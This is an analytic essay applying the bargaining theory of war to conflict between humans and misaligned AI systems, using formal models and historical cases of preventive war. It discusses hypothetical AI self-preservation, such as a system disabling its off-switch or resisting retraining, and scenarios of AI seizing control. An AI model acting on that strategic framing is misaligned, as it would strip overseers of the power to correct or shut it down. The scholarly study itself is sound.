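# Preventive conflict between humans and AI systems when power is shifting

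## The bargaining theory of war, and humans and AI systems as its two sides

The bargaining theory of war is a body of work in political science that treats war as a failed negotiation. It is used to explain why two sides that want the same thing would fight for all of it when they could agree to divide it. One of the main explanations is a shift in power. A side that expects to be weaker later may attack now, although both sides would do better under a settlement, because its opponent cannot credibly promise to honour that settlement after growing stronger.

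In the past few years, philosophers and legal scholars have begun to apply this theory to humans and AI systems. AI systems are becoming more capable, and developers cannot yet reliably give them the intended goals. If a system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers or users do not want, humans have a reason to stop it before it becomes too strong to stop, and the system has a reason to act before they do. The theory is useful because it identifies the few quantities that determine how strong these reasons are and shows how those quantities fit together.

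### The puzzle and the model

The modern theory starts from a puzzle that Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and property, and both sides know this before they begin. They could agree at the outset to whatever division the war would end in, and keep what the fighting would destroy. An explanation of war between rational opponents therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching a settlement both preferred, not just that each expected to gain from fighting. Fearon thought most standard explanations failed this test, including the claim that states fight because no higher authority prevents them.

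His example is two people bargaining over $100. If they cannot agree they may fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell models war as destroying a fraction of the prize. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this version to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). The prize, whose size is set to 1, is whatever both sides have a use for, such as computing power, energy, money and control over what AI systems do. Let p be the AI side's chance of winning an open conflict and d the share of the prize that conflict destroys. The winner takes everything that is left and the loser gets nothing, so fighting is worth p(1−d) to the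 AI side and (1−p)(1−d) to humans.

Now consider a peaceful settlement that gives the AI side a share x and leaves humans 1−x. The AI side does at least as well as by fighting if x is p(1−d) or more. Humans do at least as well if 1−x is (1−p)(1−d) or more. Both conditions hold when

p(1−d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1−p)(1−d).

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting (at each end point, one side is indifferent). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so the AI side's share can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Goldstein mistakenly gives the upper end as (1−p)(1−d), which is the humans' payoff from fighting. With these numbers, that would shrink the range to the single point 0.4.

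The upper end can also be written as p(1−d) + d, so the range of possible agreements is always d wide, which is the value that peace saves. Changing p moves the range up or down without closing it, so a stronger side gets better terms, but strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight. At p = 0.1, the AI side's share runs from 0.08 to 0.28, and at p = 0.9, it runs from 0.72 to 0.92.

Powell concludes that in the one-period model, a side that knows p and d always prefers to concede enough to avoid a fight, however much that is. Suppose humans know both values and make a single offer that the AI side can take or refuse. They can offer exactly 0.4, which the AI side has no reason to refuse, and keep 0.6, more than the 0.4 they could expect from fighting. At p = 0.9, they would have to concede 0.72, but the remaining 0.28 still exceeds the 0.08 they could expect from a fight.

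Powell calls the present division the status quo. A side is dissatisfied with it if fighting is worth more to that side than what it already holds, and the other side must then offer it more to keep the peace. Under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, so a misaligned system holds close to nothing of its own and would be dissatisfied as soon as it had any real chance of winning. Conflict need not follow, because a dissatisfied side should get an offer if a bargaining range exists. But peace between humans and a capable misaligned AI would require a new arrangement, whereas most peaceful pairs of states need only keep the one they have.

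### Why agreement fails

If the range always exists, something else must explain why wars happen, and Fearon finds two explanations that hold up. The first is that the two sides disagree about the odds of winning. In the $100 example, if each person is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Rational opponents with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so Fearon argues that the disagreement must come from information that only one side has. Telling the opponent may not help, because each side has a motive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.

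The other cause is a commitment problem. The two sides may agree completely about p and d and both see a division they prefer to fighting, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can make it keep its word. States face this problem because no world government enforces treaties. Humans and AI systems would live under working courts, but Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that courts could not enforce a contract in which the two sides promise not to destroy or disempower each other. After a breach, the victim would no longer be able to sue. The commitment problem that matters most for AI comes from an expected shift in power.

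Fearon allowed for a third cause, though he doubted that it explained many wars: some stakes cannot be divided. For example, only one prince could take the Spanish throne, and the dispute over the succession set off the Franco-Prussian war. Whether a particular AI system keeps running with its present goals also seems to have only two possible outcomes. If the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the only possible shares are 0 and 1, no possible division falls within the range.

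Powell argues that indivisibility is also a commitment problem. War over an indivisible prize is in effect a lottery: the AI side wins with probability p, humans win with probability 1−p, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize's value. The two sides could hold the same lottery without fighting. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and so avoided wars among themselves. At p = 0.5, a coin toss is worth 0.5 to each side, while fighting is worth 0.4. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 0.4 from fighting, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the losing party cannot go to court afterwards.

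The argument seems right, and it affects what one should try to fix. On Powell's account, the two sides have plenty to negotiate but no way of holding each other to the result. Someone who thinks shutdown is all-or-nothing will conclude instead that there is nothing to negotiate. A lottery that destroys nothing also deals with the problem of risk-loving sides. Fearon had to assume that neither side would rather gamble on everything than take a sure half. He found this plausible for political leaders, who mostly want to keep the territory and power they have, but we can't assume it about an AI system whose attitude to risk came out of training. But even a side that loves gambling does better with a lottery that destroys nothing than with one that destroys a fifth of the prize.

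### Preventive and preemptive attack

A side attacks preventively when it expects to be relatively weaker later, and preemptively when it expects its opponent to attack soon and gains by moving first. Both kinds of attack come up repeatedly in this literature, though people conflate them in everyday speech. According to Levy's *Preventive War* (2011), preemptors do not want war but believe they have no choice, whereas preventers want war now because they fear a war on worse terms later.

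A government acts preventively if it shuts down a misaligned system this year because next year's version could resist the order, even if it does not believe the system is about to do anything. An AI system acts preemptively if it disables its off-switch because it has learned that engineers plan to use the switch tomorrow. Each kind of action can provoke the other. Goldstein notes that a rising side may foresee a preventive attack and strike first. In Levy's terms, that strike is preemptive, even though fear of the other side's preventive motive prompts it.

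Levy also warns against sorting whole wars into these categories. He prefers to speak of a preventive motive, which may be one cause among several, and says he can think of no historical case in which that motive was enough by itself to cause war. Similarly, growing AI capability might give humans a reason to attack, but whether they do will also depend on other factors.

### Which AI systems the model covers

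Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems that have goals conflicting with those of humans, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Salib and Goldstein use almost the same conditions in their law article, but describe the third as "moderate power".

Having a goal, in this sense, means acting in ways that tend to bring about particular states of the world. It requires no consciousness or feeling. An AI system's goals may conflict with human ones because developers do not write them in directly. Developers reward behaviour during training, and a system can learn a goal that fits the rewards but differs from the one they intended. Salib and Goldstein describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets along the course earned points. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. That program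 threatened nobody, but almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. Quite different misaligned goals would therefore lead to similar conflicts with the people who control the resources and can switch the system off.

Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict what others will do and plan around it. A system without it could still do damage, but it would not make or weigh offers. There is fairly strong evidence that current models can reason this way. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises and counted how often they reasoned about commitment, meaning the ways a side can bind itself to a threat or promise. Claude did so explicitly in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. How closely Claude's actions matched its signals depended on the level of escalation. They matched 84% of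 the time at low levels, but in the middle range Claude went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. The researchers assigned the models their roles in these games, so the results are evidence about whether models can think strategically, but little evidence about whether they have goals of their own.

The theory applies only when neither side is far more powerful than the other. A system much weaker than humans may have conflicting goals, but it cannot put up a fight, so p is close to zero. Humans lose almost nothing by switching it off and have no need to offer it anything. For the other extreme, where the AI system is far stronger, Goldstein gives the example of people stepping on anthills. People do not bargain with ants because they lose nothing by crushing them.

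With d fixed at 0.2, there is a bargaining range even at p = 0.99, from 0.792 to 0.992, so a high p does not by itself put an AI system outside the model. But Goldstein argues that as the gap in power grows, the stronger side can win with smaller losses, so d falls towards zero. The bargaining range, whose width is d, shrinks with it. The model then gives no reason to expect peace and is of little use in predicting what the stronger side will do, which depends on its goals alone. Goldstein focuses on the wide middle ground between very weak and very powerful systems, where a system could mount serious cyberattacks or help make biological weapons but would still run a real risk of losing.

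A reader's comment under *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the forum post that introduced Goldstein's paper, objects that the bargaining model assumes an AI one can negotiate with. The commenter writes that the danger from AI may be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, with which no one can negotiate. The objection fails as a criticism of the model, which excludes such systems from the start, but it is harder to dismiss as a forecast. How much bargaining theory can describe depends on how long AI systems stay in the middle range between harmless and overwhelming. It will describe very little of what happens if they pass through that range in a few months, and a good deal if they take years.

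### What counts as an attack, and who acts

Goldstein defines war broadly, as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict for the sake of some goal. Even this definition is too narrow for the question of who gains by moving first, because the most likely first move by humans is nonviolent. Salib and Goldstein describe that move as ordinary business. A company whose AI system shares 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law allows this. Replacing or reprogramming the system would completely defeat its present goals, and they add that forcing it to work for human goals would frustrate its own almost as reliably. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly defines the human strike in its two-player game as an attempt to shut down or contain the AI, and the AI's hostile move as seizing control.

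An attack by humans means shutting an AI system down, retraining it or fully confining it against its goals. An attack by an AI system means ending humans' ability to do those things. The two are very unequal. Engineers could carry out the human attack as routine work without thinking of it as hostile, whereas the AI's attack would be a catastrophe however it was described. But both settle who gets the stake by force and with some loss, which is all the model requires.

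The AI side does not need a government either. Goldstein considers the objection that scattered AI systems could never coordinate well enough to threaten states. He suggests that they might go on strike against companies that employ them, pool funds, protect one another, or run large corporations in their own interest. His better reply is that war does not require a state on each side. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised guerrillas fight them. The AI side could be one very capable system, a swarm of identical copies or a coalition of different systems. Goldstein holds that these differences matter less than the structure of the game the two sides are playing.

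That last claim assumes that each side acts as one, which is a large simplification. *From Conflict to Coexistence* criticises Salib and Goldstein's first model for setting a unified humanity against a single AI and giving each only the choice to attack or ignore the other. Fearon also treats each state as a single actor, and says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject.

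Powell shows that leaders' personal stakes can prevent a settlement that would benefit both sides. Suppose that p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, as before, and that human leaders enjoy 80% of whatever humans get if they stay in power and 20% if they lose it. Victory would guarantee that they stay, while a settlement would give them an even chance. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 to them. A settlement that gives humans a share y is worth 0.5 × 0.8y + 0.5 × 0.2y = 0.5y, so the leaders will refuse any y below 0.64. But the AI side will not leave humans more than 0.6. The leaders will therefore refuse every deal the AI side would accept, even though some of those deals would leave both humanity as a whole and the AI side better off than fighting. A company racing its competitors, or a minister facing an election, could be in a similar position.

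If the AI side is divided, a bargaining range may still exist in theory, but a swarm or loose coalition has nobody who can accept terms for all its members, and a promise from some does not bind the rest. Conflict can therefore occur without an AI government, and the lack of one may well make peace harder to reach.

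## How an expected shift in power makes agreement fail

In the one-period model, humans can always find an offer that both sides prefer to fighting, however strong the AI side is. That result depends on the settlement being final. If bargaining continues, either side can reopen the settlement next year, when the odds of winning a fight may have changed. Powell shows that peace can then fail even though both sides know the odds and both lose something by fighting.

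In his model, a new stake of size 1 arrives every period, and humans offer the AI side a share, which it can accept or refuse by fighting. The winner of a fight takes the whole stake in that period and all later ones, minus a fraction d that is permanently lost. The AI side would win a fight with probability p in the first period and p+s in any later period, where s is the shift in power. Both sides discount next period's stake by a factor β, so with β = 0.9, a stake of 1 next period counts as 0.9 today.

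### Attacking now or waiting

Humans are the declining side and must choose between attacking in the first period and waiting. Each choice gives them an endless stream of shares. The streams can be compared by their average share per period, with a weight of 1−β on the first period and β on all later periods together.

If humans attack now, they win with probability 1−p and then hold 1−d in every period. Attacking is therefore worth (1−p)(1−d).

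If they wait, the best they can hope for in the first period is the whole stake, which is 1. From the second period on, the AI side could expect (p+s)(1−d) from a fight and will refuse anything less. Humans offer exactly that much and keep 1−(p+s)(1−d). They do better by attacking now if

(1−p)(1−d) > (1−β) + β[1−(p+s)(1−d)].

The left side is the value of fighting while the odds are still good. On the right, 1−β is the value of holding everything for one more period, and the bracket is what humans keep in each later period after conceding enough to a stronger opponent to prevent a fight.

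As β approaches 1, one more period of holding everything counts for almost nothing beside the endless future that follows it. The term 1−β disappears and the condition becomes (1−p)(1−d) > 1−(p+s)(1−d). Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

s(1−d) > d.

The left side is now the extra share that the AI side will be able to demand once it is stronger, and the right side is what a fight destroys. Patient humans attack if the left side is larger. The AI side's current chance of winning, p, no longer appears, so patient humans have as much reason to attack an AI side with a 1% chance of winning today as one with a 30% chance, if they expect that chance to rise by the same amount.

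If p = 0.1 and d = 0.2 (illustrative values, not estimates), attacking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to humans. Fully patient humans who wait will keep 0.92 − 0.8s, so they would attack if they expected a shift s above 0.25, which would raise the AI side's chance of winning from 0.1 to more than 0.35. Less patient humans would attack only if they expected a larger shift, above about 0.29 at β = 0.9 and above 0.6 at β = 0.5. Below β = 0.35, humans would not attack even if they expected the AI side to become certain of winning.

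In this model, patience makes conflict more likely. A government that cares about the next century has reason to attack, while a minister who thinks only as far as the next election will let the AI side grow. In repeated games, by contrast, patience usually helps cooperation, because a player who cheats today loses the benefits of cooperating later.

### Fear of a bad peace

In this calculation, if humans wait, the AI side never attacks them, even once it is strong. Fearon, who built the first version of the model, stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", whereas in the usual account it fears a later attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia. On Fearon's reading, the war was fought to stop a single state from gaining so much control over oil that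 it could bargain from a strong position with countries that needed it.

Humans could have a reason to shut down a misaligned system early even if researchers could show that it would never start a violent conflict. They might expect it to use its growing strength to win more computing power, more independence or a veto over its own retraining. To be reassured, they would need evidence that the system would not use its strength this way, which is a much stronger claim about its goals.

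Fearon also notes that the declining side has its own commitment problem. If humans could commit to fighting later rather than giving way, the AI side would gain nothing from its new strength and humans would have no need to attack now. But the threat is hard to believe, because the AI side knows that once it has an even chance of winning, humans will concede 0.4 of the stake and keep 0.6 rather than fight.

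### Why the AI side cannot buy peace

Humans may attack early even though the AI side has a great deal to lose from an attack and would be expected to offer them something to prevent it. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.1 to 0.5 and β = 0.9. Attacking is worth 0.72 to humans and waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, so they attack.

Both sides know they would do better than fighting if the AI side promised to take only 0.3 of the stake in each later period, instead of the 0.4 its strength would let it demand, and kept that promise. Humans would get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, slightly more than from attacking. The AI side would get 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, more than three times the 0.08 it can expect from a fight today. But when the next period comes, the AI side can demand 0.4, and humans will concede it rather than fight. So even a sincere promise to stop at 0.3 gives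 humans no reason not to attack now, unless something will make the AI side keep it later.

The remaining option is for the temporarily weak side to compensate the other in advance. Powell points out that it can hand over at most the whole of the present stake, and the formula already assumes that it does. In this example that isn't enough, because humans would have to receive 1.8 times the whole stake in the first period for waiting to be as good as attacking. At β = 0.99 they would have to receive 12.6 times the stake, because a single period's transfer has to make up for a permanent loss.

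A rising state that holds half of a disputed region can benefit its neighbour by giving up that half for a while. An AI system has little it can concede now, because humans already hold nearly all of the stake. It might offer work it had been holding back, such as a valuable invention, but in the example with β = 0.9 that work would have to be worth 80% of everything at stake in the period. Giving up some of its future strength would address the problem directly, but conceding power itself raises further difficulties.

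### How much the threshold depends on who sets the terms

The threshold of 0.25 depends on the assumption that humans make the offers, which favours peace. Even after the shift, they give the AI side only what it could get by fighting and keep the whole value of avoiding the fight. Powell observes that a side with more bargaining power can absorb a larger adverse shift. Humans may not keep this bargaining power. Companies now decide the terms on which AI systems run, but a system with an even chance of winning a conflict could well be the one making demands.

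If the AI side made the demands, it would leave humans only what they could expect to get by fighting. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the smallest shift that makes attacking now the better choice varies as follows.

| Who gains from avoiding a fight after the shift | β close to 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Both sides equally | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| The AI side | almost any rise | 0.04 | 0.35 |

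At β = 0.9, losing the power to set terms lowers the threshold from 0.29 to 0.04. Humans who expect to bargain from a weaker position later therefore have reason to act now, even on small changes.

The threshold also depends on how long the damage from war lasts. In Fearon's version, each side suffers a loss from war only once. A patient side gives that loss little weight against an endless future, so almost any expected rise in the opponent's strength is reason enough to attack. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction of the stake in every later period, so the loss stays large however patient the two sides are.

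Either version could fit a conflict with AI. A company that deletes a misaligned model loses its work until a replacement is ready. If the company loses 20% of the stake in each of five periods, then at β = 0.99 the average loss over all periods is about 1%, and a rise of little more than one percentage point in the AI side's chance of winning would justify the attack. A conflict that wrecked power grids and killed many people would have a much larger d. Anyone who uses the model to argue that humans should strike early or hold back has to say which of these conflicts they mean.

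### Powell's general condition

The preventive-war result is one case of a more general condition. Let A be what the AI side can secure by fighting now, A′ what it will be able to secure next period, and H what humans can secure now, all expressed as average shares per period. Agreement breaks down if

βA′ − A > 1 − (A + H).

The left side measures the shift in power over one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what is left of the stake after each side gets what it could take by force. In the example of a jump to 0.5, with β = 0.9, A is 0.08, A′ is 0.4 and H is 0.72. The shift, 0.36 − 0.08 = 0.28, exceeds the surplus, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the two sides fight.

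The condition depends on what each side can secure, so it covers more than the odds of winning. Even if the AI side's chance of winning stays the same, A also rises if that side would lose less by fighting, for instance because it no longer needs people to keep its data centres running. A first-strike advantage can work in the same way, since a side that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

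The condition assumes that neither side can commit to future divisions of the stake, that each can use force to lock in an expected share of everything to come, that using force destroys part of the stake, and that the amounts the two sides can lock in change over time. Powell finds the same structure in models of coups, long civil wars, and politicians who tie up a policy in bureaucracy so that their successors cannot change it. Since this structure doesn't depend on anything peculiar to states, there is some reason to think it also applies to humans and AI systems.

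The assumption that winning locks in the result is weaker for AI. A state that conquers its rival usually ends the threat from that rival permanently, but a company that shuts down one misaligned system may face another a few years later, trained by the company itself or a competitor. In the earlier example of a jump to 0.5 at β = 0.9, humans might attack and win, but a successor with an even chance of winning might later appear and take 40% of what remains. Attacking is then better than waiting only if the successor takes at least 13 periods to appear. A shutdown that delays the problem by five periods is worth 0.55 to humans, compared with 0.64 for doing nothing. The preventive argument for attacking a single system is therefore much weaker than the argument for an attack combined with a lasting halt.

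### Large shifts, fast shifts and the length of a period

Powell concludes that large and rapid shifts lead to war, which suggests that slowing a shift down should help. Suppose the AI side's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A single jump meets the condition for breakdown, but if the rise is split into four steps of 0.1, none of the steps does. For fully patient humans, each step is well below the threshold of 0.25. At β = 0.9, the left side of the general condition is 0.064 for the first step and falls to 0.04 for the last, well below the surplus of 0.2.

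But agreement can fail even when the condition is not met, because the condition is sufficient for a breakdown but not necessary, and it covers only one period ahead. Humans who can foresee all four steps will compare fighting now with the whole path. At best they hold everything for four periods and then keep 0.6 for ever, which is worth 1 − 0.4β⁴ on average. At β = 0.9 this is 0.74, more than the 0.72 from attacking, so the peace holds. At β = 0.95 it is 0.67, less than 0.72, so humans attack at the outset even though no single step would have provoked them.

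Krainin (2015) derives a condition of this longer-sighted kind. He finds that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. The example shows why a side might delay if the AI side's chance of winning instead goes from 0.1 to 0.12 and then to 0.5, with β = 0.9. Attacking at once is worth 0.72 to humans, but holding the whole stake for one period and then attacking is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.704 = 0.73. Humans therefore wait and attack just before the large step. So peace while AI power grows slowly is poor evidence that there will be peace when it grows quickly.

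Whether a shift meets Powell's condition also depends on how long a period is. Suppose that the rise from 0.1 to 0.5 takes a year. With yearly periods, it is a single jump of 0.4, which meets the condition, but with quarterly periods the same rise is four steps of 0.1, none of which does. The length of a period therefore needs a separate justification. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, suggests that it covers both the time a side needs to answer an offer and the time it takes to turn newly gained resources into military strength. For AI, that would be the time humans need to decide on a response and carry it out, together with the time it takes to turn new chips or a new training method into a system that could do better in a conflict.

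Measuring the shift in calendar time avoids some of the difficulty. If humans give next year 0.9 times the weight of this year, a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 makes attacking better than the best available peace if the rise takes less than about 3.4 years. With a yearly weight of 0.95 the limit is about 7 years, and with 0.99 it is about 35. A slower shift reduces the reason to attack, but how slow it must be depends heavily on how much humans care about the distant future. A delay of a year or two would make little difference to a very patient government.

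Fearon's 1996 paper also describes a setting in which gradual change keeps the peace. Two states divide territory, and the share each holds now determines its odds of winning a war in the next period. Each period, the growing state takes the largest slice that its opponent would rather lose than fight over. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the slice is the opponent's one-off cost of war multiplied by (1−β)². With β = 0.9 and a war that costs as much as two periods' income from the whole territory, that is 2% of the territory per period. The two states never fight, but the shrinking one eventually disappears, so this kind of peace might be little comfort to humans.

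War becomes possible again in Fearon's game if a small concession causes a sudden jump in strength, as when an army gains a crossing over a river that had protected its opponent. If both sides are very patient, a jump of any size can be enough. Powell attributes this to the game treating the damage from war as a one-time loss, which matters less the more patient the sides are. If fighting instead permanently destroys a fraction d of what is in dispute, and the declining side makes the offers, the jump must be at least d/(1−d) for war to occur. With d = 0.2, this threshold is 0.25, the same as in the preventive-war model.

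In Fearon's game, power shifts only when one side concedes territory, so the declining side can stop the shift by refusing to concede more. Humans are in that position when they decide whether to give an AI system money, legal rights or access to a network. But most AI progress comes from research and training that continue whatever the two sides agree. In that case, the AI side's chance of winning rises by another 0.1 whether or not humans concede anything.

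## Whether shifting power has caused wars between states

Under the formal condition, a large, fast shift in power can make war rational. In most of the historical cases that seem to fit, historians disagree about whether governments went to war for this reason.

### Germany and Russia before 1914

The most discussed case is Germany in 1914. Russia was reforming its army and modernising its railways, and would finish both by 1917. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war on two fronts against Russia and its ally France. They wanted war while they could still win it, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Levy gives this as an example of a state that prefers to provoke a preventive war so that its opponent takes the blame.

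Other scholars explain the war differently. According to *The New History of World War I*, newer evidence strongly suggests that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing it would probably be long and bloody. On that reading, they acted more from ambition than from fear of decline. *Was the first world war a preventive war?* (2014) looks to Austria-Hungary and its conflict with Serbia for an alternative explanation.

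These accounts can be compatible. A government that wants to dominate a continent also has reason to start a war before its neighbour's railways are finished, so fear of Russia's strength by 1917 could explain the timing of the war even if ambition explains its aim. Russia's behaviour is harder to explain, because the theory implies that a rising state should delay war. Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 when it could have waited until its army was ready. He suggests that one side may have misjudged how power was changing, or that the two sides were looking at different aspects of power.

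### Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor

The motive for Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is clearer. Israeli leaders feared an Iraqi bomb, which would have shifted power in a single step. The strike destroyed the reactor and did not lead to a war.

After Israel's strike, Iraq developed a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Some scholars think the strike bought Israel valuable time, while others think it drove Iraq into a larger and better hidden effort. Levy says a government considering such a strike has to weigh how the target might respond, how much damage the strike would do and how soon the target could rebuild. If rebuilding would take only a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk.

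### When the motive is strong

Many large shifts in power have passed without a preventive war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or, later, China to stop them from building nuclear weapons. When the United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century, Britain accommodated it.

Levy's hypotheses about when the preventive motive is strong help explain these cases. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, he proposed that the motive's strength depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, how likely it thinks a future war is, and its chances of victory. His later article adds that a permanent shift is more dangerous than a temporary one. Speed matters partly because leaders treat it as a sign of how far the shift will go, and partly because a fast shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach an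 understanding with the rival.

The number of other powers also matters. A declining state with several strong neighbours can look for allies among them, and a preventive war might leave it weaker against the rest. Britain was in roughly this position in the 1890s, when it also had to consider France, Russia and Germany. The United States faced no third power of similar strength in 1949, so this doesn't explain why it did not fight a preventive war over the Soviet bomb. The expected losses from a war probably mattered more there, since the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe.

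Domestic politics can also hold leaders back. An elected leader has to face the consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to a successor, which corresponds to a low β in the model. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Levy quotes, thought that gambling everything on a speculative long-term gain was "normally most uncharacteristic of politicians". The Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) said that an American war against Iraq would be the first preventive war fought by a democracy. Levy thinks the claim that democracies never fight such wars is too strong, and one of his examples is Israel's 1956 campaign against Egypt, which followed a large Czech arms sale to Egypt. He also cites psychological evidence that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which would make leaders of declining states more willing to gamble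 than Brodie supposed.

Britain's decision not to fight Germany in 1936 shows how hard it is to establish why a war did not happen. One explanation Levy reports is that British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Another is that they feared even a successful war would leave an unstable and illegitimate peace. Waiting helped Britain learn what kind of adversary Germany was, but it also gave Germany time to rearm. Powell argues that Britain fought in 1939 because it had become confident that it was unwilling to satisfy Hitler.

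### What the statistics show

Case studies of wars cannot show how often a shift in power leads to war, because they leave out the shifts that ended peacefully. *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (Lemke 2003) was the first general statistical attempt to include them. It found that the preventive motive was often present when states went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. A teaching exercise, *Commitment Problems*, has a similar result for pairs of neighbouring states and pairs that include a major power from 1816 to 2010. It compares changes in their relative capabilities with the outbreak of military disputes in the year before. Larger shifts are associated with more disputes, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

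These weak results may reflect poor measurement. The theory is about what leaders expect, but the exercise measures what happened a year later. Its index of national capabilities also changes slowly, with a median shift of 0.05 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. Levy points out that the standard indicators miss the sudden steps that seem to have alarmed governments most, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway, which contributed to Japan's decision to attack in 1904.

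*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) deals with the first difficulty by building a statistical forecast of each state's future power to stand in for leaders' expectations. The theory fits the evidence better with this measure. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start one.

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, asks which shifts in power are most dangerous. In the basic model, patient states respond to the size of the shift and ignore the current odds of winning. Schub adds that a war against a weak state does less damage than one against a strong state, and that its outcome is more certain, which matters to leaders who dislike risk. Each addition means that a smaller shift is enough to cause war when the rising state starts out weak.

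The destructiveness of fighting can by itself have a large effect on whether a shift in power leads to an attack. Suppose the rising side has a 5% chance of winning today, and fighting would destroy 5% of the stake now but 20% after the shift. A patient opponent that will still set the terms after the shift would attack now if it expected the rising side's chance of winning to grow by more than about 7 percentage points. If fighting destroyed 20% in both periods, the expected increase would have to exceed 25 points.

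On a poster for the same project, Schub tested this on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 shifts between major powers, comparing the two sides by their military spending. The probability of preventive conflict was 16% when the sides were about as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq were after 1976, and 21 percentage points higher when they were as unequal as the United States and Iraq in the 1990s. If this is right, the danger is greatest long before the rising side catches up, which would help explain why the United States tolerated a Soviet bomb but not the prospect of an Iraqi one.

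Civil wars also provide indirect evidence. Powell reports that 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, whereas 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength, so disagreement about the odds doesn't explain well why they keep fighting. An inability to trust any settlement explains it better.

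### Shifts that the threat of war prevents

Schub notes that states do not start to grow stronger at random. A state that expects to be attacked for building a bomb may never try, and then no shift appears in the data. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) analyze this effect when a state's power grows through its own military investment. If its rival can see the investment, the rival would attack before the new weapons were ready. The state would gain nothing by investing, so it does not invest and there is no war.

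If the rival can't see the investment, the state may hope to finish it in secret and reveal its new strength when it's too late for the rival to prevent it. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

A small addition to the condition in the previous section shows how little evidence might be enough. Let q be the probability that the rising side is secretly arming, and suppose its opponent will learn the truth only after the shift. A patient opponent that sets the terms will attack if

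q × s(1−d) > d.

With s = 0.5 and d = 0.2, a state attacks if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to be arming. If a strike would destroy only 5% of the stake (d = 0.05), a probability of about 11% is enough. Strikes that destroy less are therefore more likely to hit states that were not arming. In 2003 American leaders used fears of a nuclear weapon to justify invading Iraq, and afterwards found no active nuclear programme.

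A related result in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) is that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. These shifts are especially hard to study because most of the ones leaders feared never happened.

### Cheaper substitutes for war

Declining states often respond to a rising rival without going to war. They can rearm, find allies or rebuild their economies, though Powell notes that deterring an opponent indefinitely may cost more than a single attempt to eliminate it.

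A declining state can also try to slow the shift directly. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) describes a model by Schram in which the state does this through low-level conflict, or "hassling". This could include sabotage or repeated small raids. Hassling wastes resources on both sides, but it can keep the shift small enough to avoid a full war.

In Liu and Wen's own model, the rising state accepts a loss from a trade barrier. The barrier reduces what the two economies produce together, and so what a preventive war could win. They assume that war would make the barrier permanent, whereas in peacetime the rising state will remove it once the shift is over. Suppose attacking is worth 0.72 of the full stake to a patient declining state and waiting is worth 0.6, so it attacks. If a barrier cuts the present stake to 60% of its potential, attacking is worth only 0.43 and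 the state prefers to wait.

This argument has been applied to the United States and China. Trade barriers between them remained substantial until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Removing the barriers increased trade and China's relative power, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. This sequence fits the argument, but more than 16 years passed between China's entry and the trade war, and a single case cannot rule out other causes.

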